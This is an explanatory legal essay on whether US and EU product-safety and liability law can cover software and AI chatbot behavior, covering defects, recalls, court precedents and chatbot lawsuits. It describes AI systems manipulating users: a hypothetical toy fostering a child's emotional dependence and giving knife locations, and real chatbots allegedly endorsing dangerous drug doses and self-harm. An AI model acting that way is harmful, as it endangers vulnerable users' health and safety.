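# Can product-safety law built for physical hazards govern software behavior?

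## How product-safety law works and what changes when the product is software

Product-safety law requires companies to keep dangerous goods off the market, fix or take back any that reach people, and pay for the injuries they cause. Legislators wrote it for things that burn, cut, choke or crash. Many of those things now run on software, and some hold conversations. Regulators and courts have started to apply the old law to code, and some have applied it to the words an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces. Some lawyers think existing law already covers a model's behavior, some would limit product law to physical hazards, and others want a separate law for software that uses the same tools.

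### Who prevents, who corrects and who pays

In the United States, industry is mostly responsible for preventing hazards before products are sold. Congress created the federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), in 1972. The agency covers about 15,000 types of product, according to its *Product Safety Planning, Reporting, and Recall Handbook* (2021). Since 1981 Congress has generally let it write a mandatory safety rule only where voluntary standards would not reduce the risk enough or too few companies would follow them. *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018), a Congressional Research Service report, counts about 40 mandatory rules and bans under that act since the agency began, most of them issued before the 1981 restriction. For other products, the CPSC relies mainly on voluntary standards that trade groups, testing bodies and consumer advocates negotiate, often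 with CPSC staff taking part. The agency cannot punish a company merely for ignoring a voluntary standard. Children's products are regulated more strictly. In 2008 Congress ordered mandatory rules for certain toys, and an accredited outside laboratory must test any children's product that falls under a CPSC rule.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), places a general duty on companies to supply only safe consumer products. It has applied since 13 December 2024. A safe product carries no risk in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, or only the minimum risk compatible with that use. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a sharp edge, and risk is the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm combined with how bad the harm would be. Before sale, the manufacturer must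 carry out a risk analysis, and it must keep the technical file for ten years. If the product meets a European standard that the EU has officially listed, authorities presume that it is safe with respect to the risks that standard covers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) describes the GPSR as a safety net under the EU's more specific product laws. Toys have their own law, for example, so the GPSR's safety requirement covers only the risks which that law leaves out.

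In both the EU and the United States, the company is the first to be responsible for correcting a dangerous product after sale. An EU manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately correct it, warn consumers and notify the authorities in every member state where it sold the product. It must also report accidents that kill someone or seriously damage their health. National market surveillance authorities, which check goods on sale, can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a product. They alert one another through an EU system called Safety Gate. In the United States, the CPSC does this work nationwide.

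Courts handle compensation for harm. A refund through the CPSC covers the price of a toaster but not the burn it caused, so an injured American sues for the injury, usually under state law. Many such claims rest on strict liability, which requires the plaintiff to prove a defect but not carelessness. A company that follows the CPSC's rules can still be liable, because Congress preserved liability at common law and under state statutes. In the EU, national courts will apply the new Product Liability Directive (PLD), which makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

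Lawsuits can also lead to product corrections. A manufacturer has 30 days to notify the CPSC once three suits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model have ended in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within one of the two-year periods set by US law.

### What counts as a defect

Much of product-safety law depends on whether a product has a "defect", which is a legal finding that it is less safe than the law requires because of how the maker built it, designed it or failed to warn about it. The CPSC's *16 CFR Part 1115* (2019), the regulation that explains companies' reporting duties, gives a physical example of each kind.

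A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan. The CPSC's example is an electric appliance whose casing can carry full-line voltage because of a production error. Other units of the same appliance may be safe. A design defect makes every unit dangerous, even though the factory built each one as intended. The CPSC's example is a kite made of electrically conductive material and long enough to tangle in power lines while someone on the ground can still touch it. The conductive material also adds to the kite's beauty. A warning defect lies in the instructions. The CPSC treats a power tool that comes without adequate safety warnings as defective even if nobody has reported an injury.

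A dangerous product is not necessarily defective. A kitchen knife can cause serious injury, but it has to be sharp to be useful, and the CPSC judges that its usefulness outweighs the risk. In such cases, the agency considers factors such as how necessary the product is, who is exposed to the risk, how obvious the risk is, and whether the maker could foresee misuse.

The CPSC's most relevant example for software may be a garage exhaust fan. The maker advertises that the fan will switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but it doesn't, and nobody knows why. The CPSC considers the fan defective because people rely on it to clear the fumes. So the CPSC, at least, can find a product defective without knowing why it failed. However, the CPSC limits these criteria to its own statute, and courts apply their own tests to compensation claims.

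### How a US recall happens

Under section 2064 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a product presents a "substantial product hazard" if it violates a safety rule or has a defect, and the violation or defect creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. A defect can create such a risk because of its pattern, the number of units sold, the severity of the risk or other factors, and any one of these may be enough. CPSC staff take the view that a single defective unit can qualify if an injury is likely or could be serious.

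Companies must report possible hazards well before anyone has decided whether a product meets that test. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must report once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect *could* create a substantial product hazard. The same duty applies to a violation of a safety rule or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The statute requires companies to report "immediately", which the CPSC reads as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether its information is reportable may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. The CPSC counts from when the information reaches an employee who should recognize its significance, and allows at most five working days for it to reach the chief executive or the person in charge of reporting. The duty applies even if the company hasn't found the cause and, according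 to the CPSC's website, even if nobody has been hurt. CPSC staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report." A company that knowingly reports late risks civil penalties.

The agency relies on these reports partly because it is small. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, writing on Mondaq, the agency had an appropriation of about $151 million and a staff of about 545 in fiscal year 2024, and the request for 2026 was for only 459 positions.

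CPSC staff then assess the report, and many reports lead to nothing further. If staff find a problem, they make a preliminary determination and grade the hazard. Class A covers products likely to cause death or grievous injury, or very likely to cause serious injury; classes B and C cover lesser risks. Next, staff and the company work out a corrective action plan, which sets out how the company will warn the public and what it will offer owners. Under a quicker option called Fast Track, a company can skip the preliminary determination if it stops sales at once, agrees to announce a recall and proposes an adequate plan.

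Nearly all of this is done by negotiation. The CPSC can order a recall, but generally only after a formal hearing before an independent presiding officer, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court. The Congressional Research Service found that the agency seldom starts these proceedings because they take so long. While one is pending, the CPSC can ask a court to halt distribution. It can also go to court separately over products that pose an imminent danger, but it has rarely done so. Only the commissioners can make the formal finding, and for about a year the agency had only one. The president removed three commissioners in May 2025 and another resigned that August, leaving only Acting Chairman Peter Feldman. Two new commissioners had restored the quorum by 8 September 2026, according to the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions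 and Lorenze* (2026).

If the Commission issues an order, it can require the company to repair the product, replace it or refund the price. Until 2008 the company chose the remedy, but now the Commission does, and it can choose more than one. The company must submit a plan for approval, and the Commission can amend the plan later if it doesn't work. When judging whether the plan works, the Commission must consider whether a repair or replacement changes what the product was meant to do. Owners pay nothing, though a refund may be smaller if they have had the product for a year or more.

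In the United States, the CPSC expects companies to use the word "recall" even when the remedy is to inspect or update a product that stays in the owner's home. In the EU, "recall" means only a measure to get the product back, and a repair at home belongs to the broader category of corrective measures.

### A talking toy and three things wrong with it

A hypothetical talking plush toy has a microphone, a speaker, a rechargeable battery and a wireless connection. When a child speaks, the toy sends the words to a remote server, where a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) generates a reply that the toy plays aloud. The toy company may well rent the model from another firm.

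The toy could have three faults. Its charging firmware, a small program stored inside the toy, could let the battery overheat. The toy could tell a child where to find the knives in the kitchen. Over several months, it could also foster emotional dependence by telling the child that nobody else understands them as well and begging them to stay whenever they want to play with someone else.

The overheating battery is a case of **code that causes a physical hazard**, here heat, and product law can handle it with little difficulty. If every toy shipped with the same faulty firmware, and that was the version its designers intended, the toy has a design defect. If the factory mistakenly loaded an outdated version onto one batch, that looks like a manufacturing defect. An engineer can find and correct the faulty instruction, then test the fix by charging a few hundred toys and measuring how hot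 they get.

A **security flaw** works differently because it causes harm only when an attacker exploits it. None of the toy's three faults is a security flaw, but an internet-connected oven that obeys anyone who enters its factory-set password would have one. The oven may sit safely in a kitchen for years until a stranger turns it on. The risk depends on the actions of people outside the maker's control, and it can rise overnight if someone publishes the password. The GPSR expressly includes protection against malicious third parties among the factors for judging whether a product is safe, where the nature of the product calls for it. A programmer can usually still locate and patch the flaw itself.

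The knife answer and the emotional dependence are **model behavior failures**, which can happen when nothing in the toy is broken. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical values inside the model until it produces useful text, so no programmer wrote the sentence about the knives or can point to the line of code behind it. Replies vary with the wording of a question, and the same question can get different replies on different days. A laboratory might therefore ask about knives fifty times, get only harmless answers, and still miss a harmful one. Test results might also soon be out of date, because whoever runs the server can replace the model overnight. A toy that passed its tests in March may behave differently in June even though the toy itself hasn't been altered.

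These two failures also differ in ways that matter legally. The knife answer could lead to a cut, and a cut that needs stitches counts as a serious injury under the CPSC's *16 CFR Part 1115*, but the child would first have to decide to open a drawer. Dependence causes no physical wound and builds up over hundreds of conversations, and a parent who read any one of them might find nothing alarming. Under the same regulation, companies should evaluate "chronic or long term health effects", but the CPSC has spent fifty years on fires and lacerations and may not have the authority to regulate what a toy says.

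### Where the answers divide

A dangerous battery in the talking bear would lead to an ordinary recall. The dispute is over what the bear says, and much of it is about what counts as the product. The US statute covers "any article, or component part thereof" that companies produce for consumers to use, which plainly includes the toy and very probably its firmware. But the model runs in a data center, perhaps under another company's control. It could give the same answer about knives through a phone app, so it would be odd for the law to cover that answer only when it comes from a plush bear.

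US product-safety law is written in terms of injury, and regulators' examples are overwhelmingly of bodily injury. The European Commission reads the EU duty more broadly, as covering chatbots and risks to mental health. If only bodily injury counts, the dependence fault may fall outside product law entirely, however badly it affects the child.

Even people who agree on both points can disagree about whether the toy is defective, and the CPSC's reasoning about the knife can support either side. A model that can talk about kitchens can also say where people keep knives, which is harmless and useful in a cooking app. In a toy for small children, the same ability is much less useful and more dangerous, so the risk could easily outweigh the benefit. It is also unclear what sort of defect this would be. The model works as its makers trained it, which suggests a design defect, but nobody designed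 the answer.

Finally, can a regulator order a fix and check that it worked? For the battery, the company sends out new firmware and someone measures the battery's temperature. To fix the conversation, the company could retrain the model, filter its replies or turn off the talking altogether. Turning off the talking would work, but it would leave the family with an ordinary plush toy, and the Commission has to take that kind of loss into account. If the company retrained the model or added a filter, CPSC staff would need a way to check that the toy no longer says these things to children who phrase their questions in ways no tester thought of. The company could also replace the model again the day after staff approved the plan.

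## The view that existing product law already covers model behavior

Some lawyers would treat what the talking bear says as part of the product. On this view, its maker already owes a family the same duties for the knife answer as for the overheating battery. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, gives one of the fullest academic defenses of this view in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). She argues that courts can apply product liability, the law of compensation for defective goods, to systems that learn and respond to their users. She thinks critics have been too quick to assume that AI needs an entirely new approach.

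Lawyers for bereaved families argue more bluntly that the harm comes from how chatbots are designed. By May 2026 claimants had filed more than two dozen lawsuits over chatbot conversations, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). Meetali Jain, who runs the nonprofit Tech Justice Law, had worked on nearly half of them. In a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that sues technology companies, Jain called ChatGPT "a product designed by people to manipulate and distort reality". The firm filed seven suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2025. The Star's *'Artificial evil'* (2025) reported that all seven complaints described the harm as "the predictable result of Defendants' deliberate design choices".

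Some consumer groups hold a similar view. Center for Humane Technology says in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* that it has long believed high-risk AI systems should count as products. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, drafted its own chatbot bill but presented it as an addition to existing law, including product liability.

Most of these people are talking about lawsuits for compensation, and winning them would not by itself give the CPSC any power over the bear's conversation.

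### General words that name no technology

Legislators wrote the basic duties of product law in terms of danger, without specifying a technology. A chatbot can endanger the consumers who use it, so supporters of this view conclude that the duties apply to chatbots unless a legislature makes an exception.

The broad wording of existing law gives this view some support. George Mason University (2026), in teaching slides on chatbot liability, describes the CPSC's task as addressing "unreasonable risks" of injury, a phrase that could cover a chatbot as well as a lawnmower. The EU's duty to sell only safe products is just as general, and the European Commission interprets it as covering chatbots.

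Courts have adapted product law to new technology before. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let people sue a carmaker even if they hadn't bought from it directly. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that precedents from the age of the stagecoach did not fit the car, because "the things subject to the principle do change". Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) places AI next in that line, after the car and mass-produced goods. Ted Mermin, who directs a consumer law center at the University of California, Berkeley, told The New York Times that "the law is built by analogy", even though an algorithm has nothing to do with the design of a cigarette.

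A law broad enough to cover model behavior may still go unused. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) find that the definitions in India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 are broad enough to include a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a coding agent that wipes a database. But the act excludes free services, which may rule out many chatbots. The paper also reports no AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts, and suggests this is because enforcement agencies lack technical capacity and consumers don't know their rights.

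Whether software counts as a "product" is harder to settle. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential but nonbinding summary of American law, defines a product as "tangible personal property". Sharkey answers that the same Restatement directs courts to consider the purposes of strict liability when the definition gives no clear answer. She gives the most weight to mass production and the risk of widespread harm. The ordinary version of ChatGPT runs on the same code for everyone, so she would call it a product. An AI agent trained on one law firm's past work looks more like a service.

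The line between products and expression is hard to draw. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court rejected product claims from people who had become severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court regarded the book's contents as ideas and expression, and distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. Sharkey notes that someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom, and asks whether the system's answer was more like the chart or the book. Her mass-production test is meant to avoid that question, but it may not, because one of the chart cases she relies on depended on the charts reaching users without individual tailoring, and a chatbot tailors every reply.

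### The company can prevent the harm most cheaply

If the party that can prevent an injury at the lowest cost has to pay for the injury, that party has a reason to prevent it. Supporters argue that the company behind a model should therefore pay, because it chooses the training data, tests the model and decides on its safeguards, while users can do none of this.

American lawyers usually trace this reasoning to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, a 1944 California Supreme Court case. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving soda bottles from a case to a refrigerator when the fourth one burst and cut her hand deeply. Someone threw the pieces away, and nobody could establish whether the cause was too much gas or weak glass. The majority let the jury infer that the bottler had been careless, since sound bottles don't ordinarily explode when handled carefully.

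Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but argued in a separate opinion that a manufacturer's liability should not depend on carelessness. He wanted the law to place responsibility "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards to life and health". He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and guard against the recurrence of others, while the public cannot. It can also insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers, when a single injury might ruin the person who suffers it. Consumers cannot investigate the manufacturing process, which is often secret. In 1965 the Restatement's second edition adopted strict liability for defective products.

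This view understandably appeals to people who sue AI companies. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that users may be unable to tell whether an AI agent has a defect, and unable to change how it works even if they can tell. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a company can make a design change once and spare every user from having to be constantly careful. The post makes an exception for malicious users, because they adapt and so are hard to guard against, while it takes a user almost no effort not to be malicious. That exception covers someone who tricks a chatbot into helping with a fraud, but not the child who asks the bear about knives.

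Users contribute to what a chatbot produces, and Sharkey compares this to *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). In that case, the US Supreme Court held that a company selling equipment such as turbines without asbestos parts could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. The majority thought the equipment maker was often better placed to warn, and the dissent thought the parts maker was, but both asked who could reduce the danger at the lowest cost. Sharkey proposes that courts ask the same question about developers and users, so that they don't have to trace each sentence to its source inside the model.

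Traynor would not have made manufacturers pay for "injuries that cannot be traced to the product as it reached the market". A bottle reaches the market once, but a company can change a hosted model many times, and a harmful reply may grow out of months of one person's messages. Supporters have a partial answer. Escola needed evidence that nothing had damaged the bottle after delivery, whereas a hosted model never leaves the company's control, and the company may have a log of the conversation.

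Traynor's rule has also narrowed, so it now fits AI less well than his reasons for it do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that strict liability has drifted back toward negligence for design and warning defects, and that plaintiffs must often show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Liability is still truly strict for manufacturing defects, which the bottle in Escola most resembles, but a chatbot that flatters everyone because of how its maker trained it doesn't resemble a manufacturing defect.

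Two other scholars prefer negligence law. Ryan Abbott wants courts to judge a computer that takes over a person's work by the standard of a reasonable person, and fears that strict liability would slow the adoption of safer machines. Bryan Choi would borrow from malpractice law, because product law examines the finished object and neglects the people who built it. Sharkey replies that courts already judge most designs by weighing risk against usefulness, much as they would in a negligence case, and that plaintiffs can cite how a developer cleaned its data or tested its model.

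### Harm that varies from user to user, as with medicines

American courts hear product liability claims about medicines, even though a medicine can help most patients and injure a few, depending on who they are and what else they take. Harm from a chatbot also varies with the user, so supporters of this view see no reason to exclude chatbots from product law just because most conversations end well.

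Whether a chatbot's answer leads to harm can depend on the user, just as a drug's effects can depend on the patient. The death of Sam Nelson, a college student, is an example. According to The Star, Nelson had been drinking and had taken a large amount of an herbal supplement when he asked ChatGPT about adding a sedative. ChatGPT warned that the combination might be unsafe but then suggested a dose. Another user might have stopped at the warning. Nelson's parents allege that the chatbot's design made it endorse bad ideas.

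The analogy to drugs also fits because knowledge of a product's effects grows after its release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires three phases of clinical trials before a company can sell a new drug, but Sharkey stresses that people know little about its effects until a larger and more varied population takes it. Companies must then watch for new risks and update their labels.

But the analogy is also weakest when it comes to those trials. No American regulator has to approve a general chatbot before its release. Drug trials keep bad drugs off the market, and they also compare people who took the drug with people who didn't, which produces evidence a later plaintiff can use. Nelson's parents have no comparable trial of ChatGPT. Patients also get many medicines only through a doctor, and a pill doesn't express ideas, so a drug company can't defend its formula as speech.

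Sharkey replies that AI should face both close review before release and lawsuits afterward, and she describes the present as a "transition period" in which lawsuits have to play a larger role. The law on medical devices supports her. *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, published in The Regulatory Review, explains that the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* blocks most product claims over devices that passed the FDA's full safety review. Devices that the FDA cleared because they resembled existing ones don't get the same protection, and the case for protecting a chatbot that has had no review would be even weaker. Even for approved products, Sharkey would let a suit proceed if it revealed a risk the FDA hadn't considered.

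This is a good answer to the claim that product liability makes sense only after official approval, but it does little to show that existing law is enough. A system modeled on medicines would need a reviewer, and chatbots don't have one.

### What companies learn after release

Pre-sale testing can't try every phrasing on every kind of user. A company that must monitor and report injuries, and may have to pay for them, will discover some dangers that its tests missed.

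The Restatement already supports a duty to warn after sale if the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk. In Sharkey's view, developers' responsibilities therefore continue after they have tested a model, filed the paperwork and released it. She describes liability as "information-forcing". Her historical example is fracking, where nobody knew enough at first to write good rules. In such cases, lawsuits by people who suffer harm can bring out facts that regulators can later use. Insurers may also help because, as a Jotwell review of her work notes, they can pool what they learn about risk from many policyholders.

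There is some evidence that lawsuits can inform lawmakers. Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* reports that emails and documents from the social media lawsuits have already featured in legislative hearings. But lawsuits reveal what went wrong in the worst cases and provide little evidence of how often it happens. They can also end early. The first American suit over a chatbot user's death survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, but the companies settled before trial.

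A company might also respond to liability by keeping fewer records. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that courts could count inadequate or selectively kept logs as evidence of a design defect.

### Why a model may be easier to correct than a toaster

To recall a toaster, a company has to find the owners and persuade them to act, but a company that hosts a model can change it on its own servers, and every user gets the new version without doing anything.

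The plaintiffs suing over ChatGPT take it for granted that existing product law covers model behavior. Nelson's parents have asked a court to pause ChatGPT Health, a service for personal medical questions. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, wants OpenAI to add safeguards by default and to stop certain conversations automatically. "The first cars didn't have seatbelts," she said in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026).

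Companies have already made changes on this scale. Character.AI, the defendant in that first suit, later barred children from using its chatbots. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the version behind many of the complaints, in February 2026. Its spokesperson responded to the Nelson suit partly by pointing out that the version Nelson used was no longer available.

In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recommend that courts order design changes overseen by an independent monitor. Their team, which includes lawyers from Jain's organization, reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, including some from tobacco and drug cases. They concluded that damages alone rarely change a company's conduct, especially if it can easily afford them.

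A company can deliver a new version of a model it hosts to every user overnight, which a toaster maker can't do with a toaster. But it can't replace copies that people have downloaded and run themselves, and an update is only useful if the new version is safer.

### What would defeat the view

In the United States, the legal finding most damaging to this view would be a high court ruling that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically seen software as a service. OpenAI has made this argument in a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and again in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. After such a ruling, families could still sue for negligence,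 but not under product law.

A ruling that chatbot replies are protected speech could have a broader effect. Eric Goldman, a technology law professor at Santa Clara University, compares chatbots to books and their engineers to authors. Claimants try to avoid the speech defense by challenging design choices, such as a missing safeguard, instead of the ideas in a reply. If courts decided that the design can't be separated from the ideas, most claims over conversation would fail, but the battery claim would survive.

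Causation is the main factual weakness of this view. In the New York Times article that The Star republished, Goldman said that finding a single cause for complex psychological harm is "just not possible in most cases". If good studies found that heavy chatbot users are harmed no more often than similar people who don't use them, few claims of emotional dependence should succeed. The argument about cheap prevention would also fail if developers could not reduce harmful replies without ruining the product, or if parents and users could prevent the harm at lower cost.

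The view may also fit chatbots better than the systems that are replacing them. *Acting with AI* finds that product liability applies cleanly where AI works as a bounded tool, but less cleanly where the harm comes from a system's authority to plan over many steps. Gabison and Xian similarly think agents become more like services as they gain autonomy.

Even some supporters of this view doubt that existing law is as ready to cover AI as the view implies. The Center for Humane Technology says that consumers currently have "no clear path to accountability" when AI products harm them. It backs the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Supporters can call the bill a clarification, but it would settle a question that they say is already settled under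 existing law.

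## The view that product law should stop at physical hazards

Supporters of this view would let a family sue under product law if a talking toy bear's battery burned a child, but not over anything the bear says. They regard its conversation as information or a service, and think courts should judge harmful words under other law, such as negligence, libel or fraud.

AI companies make this argument in court. The lawyer Rinkerman (2026) recounts in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, argued in January 2025 that product liability does not apply to a service like its own or to "intangible content and ideas". OpenAI, which also denies that ChatGPT is a product, told the court hearing the Florida State University suits that it isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360.

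Free-speech advocates have developed the argument furthest. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) makes the case on behalf of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, and cites a tracker's count of nearly 100 liability cases now facing AI developers. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), written for TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, makes a broader constitutional case. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, supports the view more cautiously. In her essay *Negligent AI Speech*, summarized by James (2023) under the same title, she suggests that courts start by treating AI output like search results or mass media when they decide what duties a company owes.

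### The mushroom guide and the flight chart

The main American precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). The two plaintiffs relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* while foraging in 1988, and both needed liver transplants. They lost on every claim against Putnam, the American publisher.

The court distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. In Tone's example, a reader would have a product claim if the binding exploded. The court noted that the Restatement's examples of products, such as tires and insecticides, were all tangible. It also thought strict liability would do society far more harm if it applied to ideas, because people would hesitate to write about anything that could lead to an injury, even beekeeping. The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule covering only instructions for dangerous activities, but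 the court rejected it because it saw no workable line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live a good life.

Other courts have reasoned similarly about games and films. Tone describes two suits. A mother whose son had died by suicide sued the maker of *Dungeons & Dragons*, and a family sued Netflix over a series that depicted a teenager's suicide. The family blamed the recommendation algorithm, but the court answered that "without the content, there would be no claim." Lawyers who argue that a chatbot's replies are a design flaw can expect the same answer.

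The best reply comes from *Winter* itself, and from the cases on pilots' charts that the court distinguished. One of them was the California Court of Appeal's *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), which arose from a 1972 jet crash in New York State. The approach chart did not show the highest land near the landing site, contrary to the chart maker's own design standards. The appeal court rejected the trial judge's view that strict liability covered only things that are dangerous in themselves, such as explosives.

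In Winter, the Ninth Circuit accepted the chart cases and compared a chart to a compass. A compass can injure someone by exploding in their hand or by malfunctioning and leading them over a cliff, and product law covers both. The court added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might belong in the same group. Winter therefore excludes ideas from product law but doesn't limit that law to physical hazards. A chatbot that identifies the mushroom in a user's photograph functions more like a compass than like an expression of ideas.

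A second reply is that Putnam, unlike a chatbot company, did not produce the words. It bought finished copies of the guide from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited them, and the court held that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. A chatbot company has no separate author to point to, because the words come from a model that the company trained and configured. This difference weakens the comparison with Putnam on negligence. It matters less for a strict liability claim, because the court objected to applying strict liability to ideas in general and was worried about authors as well as publishers.

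Another chart case strengthens that reply. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chart company Jeppesen argued that it had accurately republished a government landing procedure. The court still held Jeppesen strictly liable, because it had turned the government's text into its own graphic and presented the result as complete. A model's maker transforms its source material far more thoroughly than Jeppesen did.

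### A horseradish remedy and a risk score

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result by a different route. In 2016, an Austrian newspaper column advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the 1985 product liability directive, which the new PLD replaces.

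The court reasoned that a product's defects must lie in its own characteristics, including its presentation and use. The horseradish advice was a service that the newspaper merely carried, and it concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use. The directive did not cover services, and the court thought they needed separate legislation. The ruling protects the columnist, publisher and printer from strict liability, although the reader could still sue for fault under national law.

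Under the reasoning in Krone, the talking bear would be the medium and its conversation the service. The comparison is imperfect, though, because readers can separate a column from the paper it is printed on, while talking is the main thing the bear was sold to do. Bad conversation therefore looks more like a flaw in the toy's own characteristics. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a comment in the *European Review of Private Law*, judges the court's result correct but not all of its arguments. The ruling also interprets a directive, which legislators can change, and they have since made software a product while still excluding information.

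The American case closest to AI involves an algorithm, a risk score that New Jersey's courts used to help judges decide whom to release before trial. A man whom one of those courts had released three days earlier allegedly murdered 26-year-old Christian Rodgers, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the score, arguing that the score was a defective product.

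In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Rodgers's claim because the foundation did not distribute the score commercially and because a formula for estimating risk is neither tangible property nor similar to it. The court also agreed with the lower court that "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" are not products, and that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious First Amendment concerns.

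Companies can cite Rodgers as a case in which an appeals court refused to treat an algorithm as a product, but it is a weak precedent. The Third Circuit issued the opinion as nonbinding. Rodgers's mother never contested the court's first reason and, according to the judges, barely engaged with the definition of a product. The first reason would not help OpenAI, which sells subscriptions to the public. The score in Rodgers also went to a judge, who made the decision, whereas a chatbot responds to a child directly. The trial judge had found that the score "merely informs" a judge's decision, according to *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), published by the foundation's successor, Arnold Ventures.

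### Why companies call a hosted model a service

Someone who uses ChatGPT never takes possession of the model. The company runs it on its own computers and generates a new reply to each request, so using it is more like consulting an adviser than buying a toaster. If courts accept that comparison, an injured person has to prove much more than product law would require.

A plaintiff injured by a product can rely on strict liability, and Rinkerman notes that juries can sometimes award punitive damages, for instance if a company knew of a heightened risk and failed to study it adequately. One injured by a service normally has to prove negligence, by showing that the company owed a duty of care and caused the injury by breaching it. Bambauer explains that a claim without a duty fails early, even if the plaintiff could have proved carelessness.

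The plaintiff in one of the Florida State suits, Vandana Joshi, answers that OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT a product. This is weak evidence, since banks call their accounts products too. A 2022 ruling by a Florida trial court supports her more strongly. A man struck by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, and the court treated the company's app as a product because his claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas expressed in it. Lyft sells rides, which are a service, so a company can supply a service through software that is still a product.

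The service argument also makes liability depend on where the model runs. A small model stored inside the bear would be part of a product that a parent bought, but if the toy company moved the same model to a data center, its replies would become a service, even though the child would hear the same words. A company could then escape strict liability by hosting its models remotely, without making the bear any safer.

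### What counts as safe for a tool that does everything

An approach chart has one purpose, and the court in Fluor could compare the chart with its maker's own standards. People use a general chatbot for many purposes, from writing crime novels to asking about rashes. A detailed description of a poisoning may be excellent in a novel but dangerous in a reply to someone who is angry with a relative. Defenders of this view conclude that such a tool has no single standard of safe performance, and that a court would have to invent one after each injury.

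Tone connects this to foreseeability. The publisher of a guide to blowing up a particular building can foresee what its readers may do. The developer of a model that can explain almost anything has much less reason to foresee that attack, even if a user could get the same information from it. OpenAI made a similar argument in another of the Florida State suits, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

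But a plaintiff can challenge one omission without proposing a standard for everything a chatbot might do. Joshi's complaint alleges that ChatGPT had no adequate way to send human reviewers a conversation that signaled danger. A court can examine that claim without deciding how ChatGPT should write a crime novel. Tone accepts that repeated warnings to a developer could make later harm more foreseeable, but argues that courts should still hesitate to impose a duty that restricts speech. The argument from generality is weakest for specialized products. A company that sells a talking bear for small children has chosen the product's purpose and users, so it can hardly claim that nobody can define safe conversation for that age group.

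The argument that companies can predict little of what their models will say is also hard to reconcile with one of the free-speech arguments. Barthold contends that companies act as editors when they select training data, set a model's objectives and shape its guardrails, the restrictions on what it will say. If they exercise that much control, they have set standards that a court could hold them to. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues the opposite in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024). He reasons that because companies design these systems to "say" essentially anything, the replies do not communicate the company's own thoughts and are not its protected speech. A company that stresses how little it can predict its model's replies therefore looks less like an editor.

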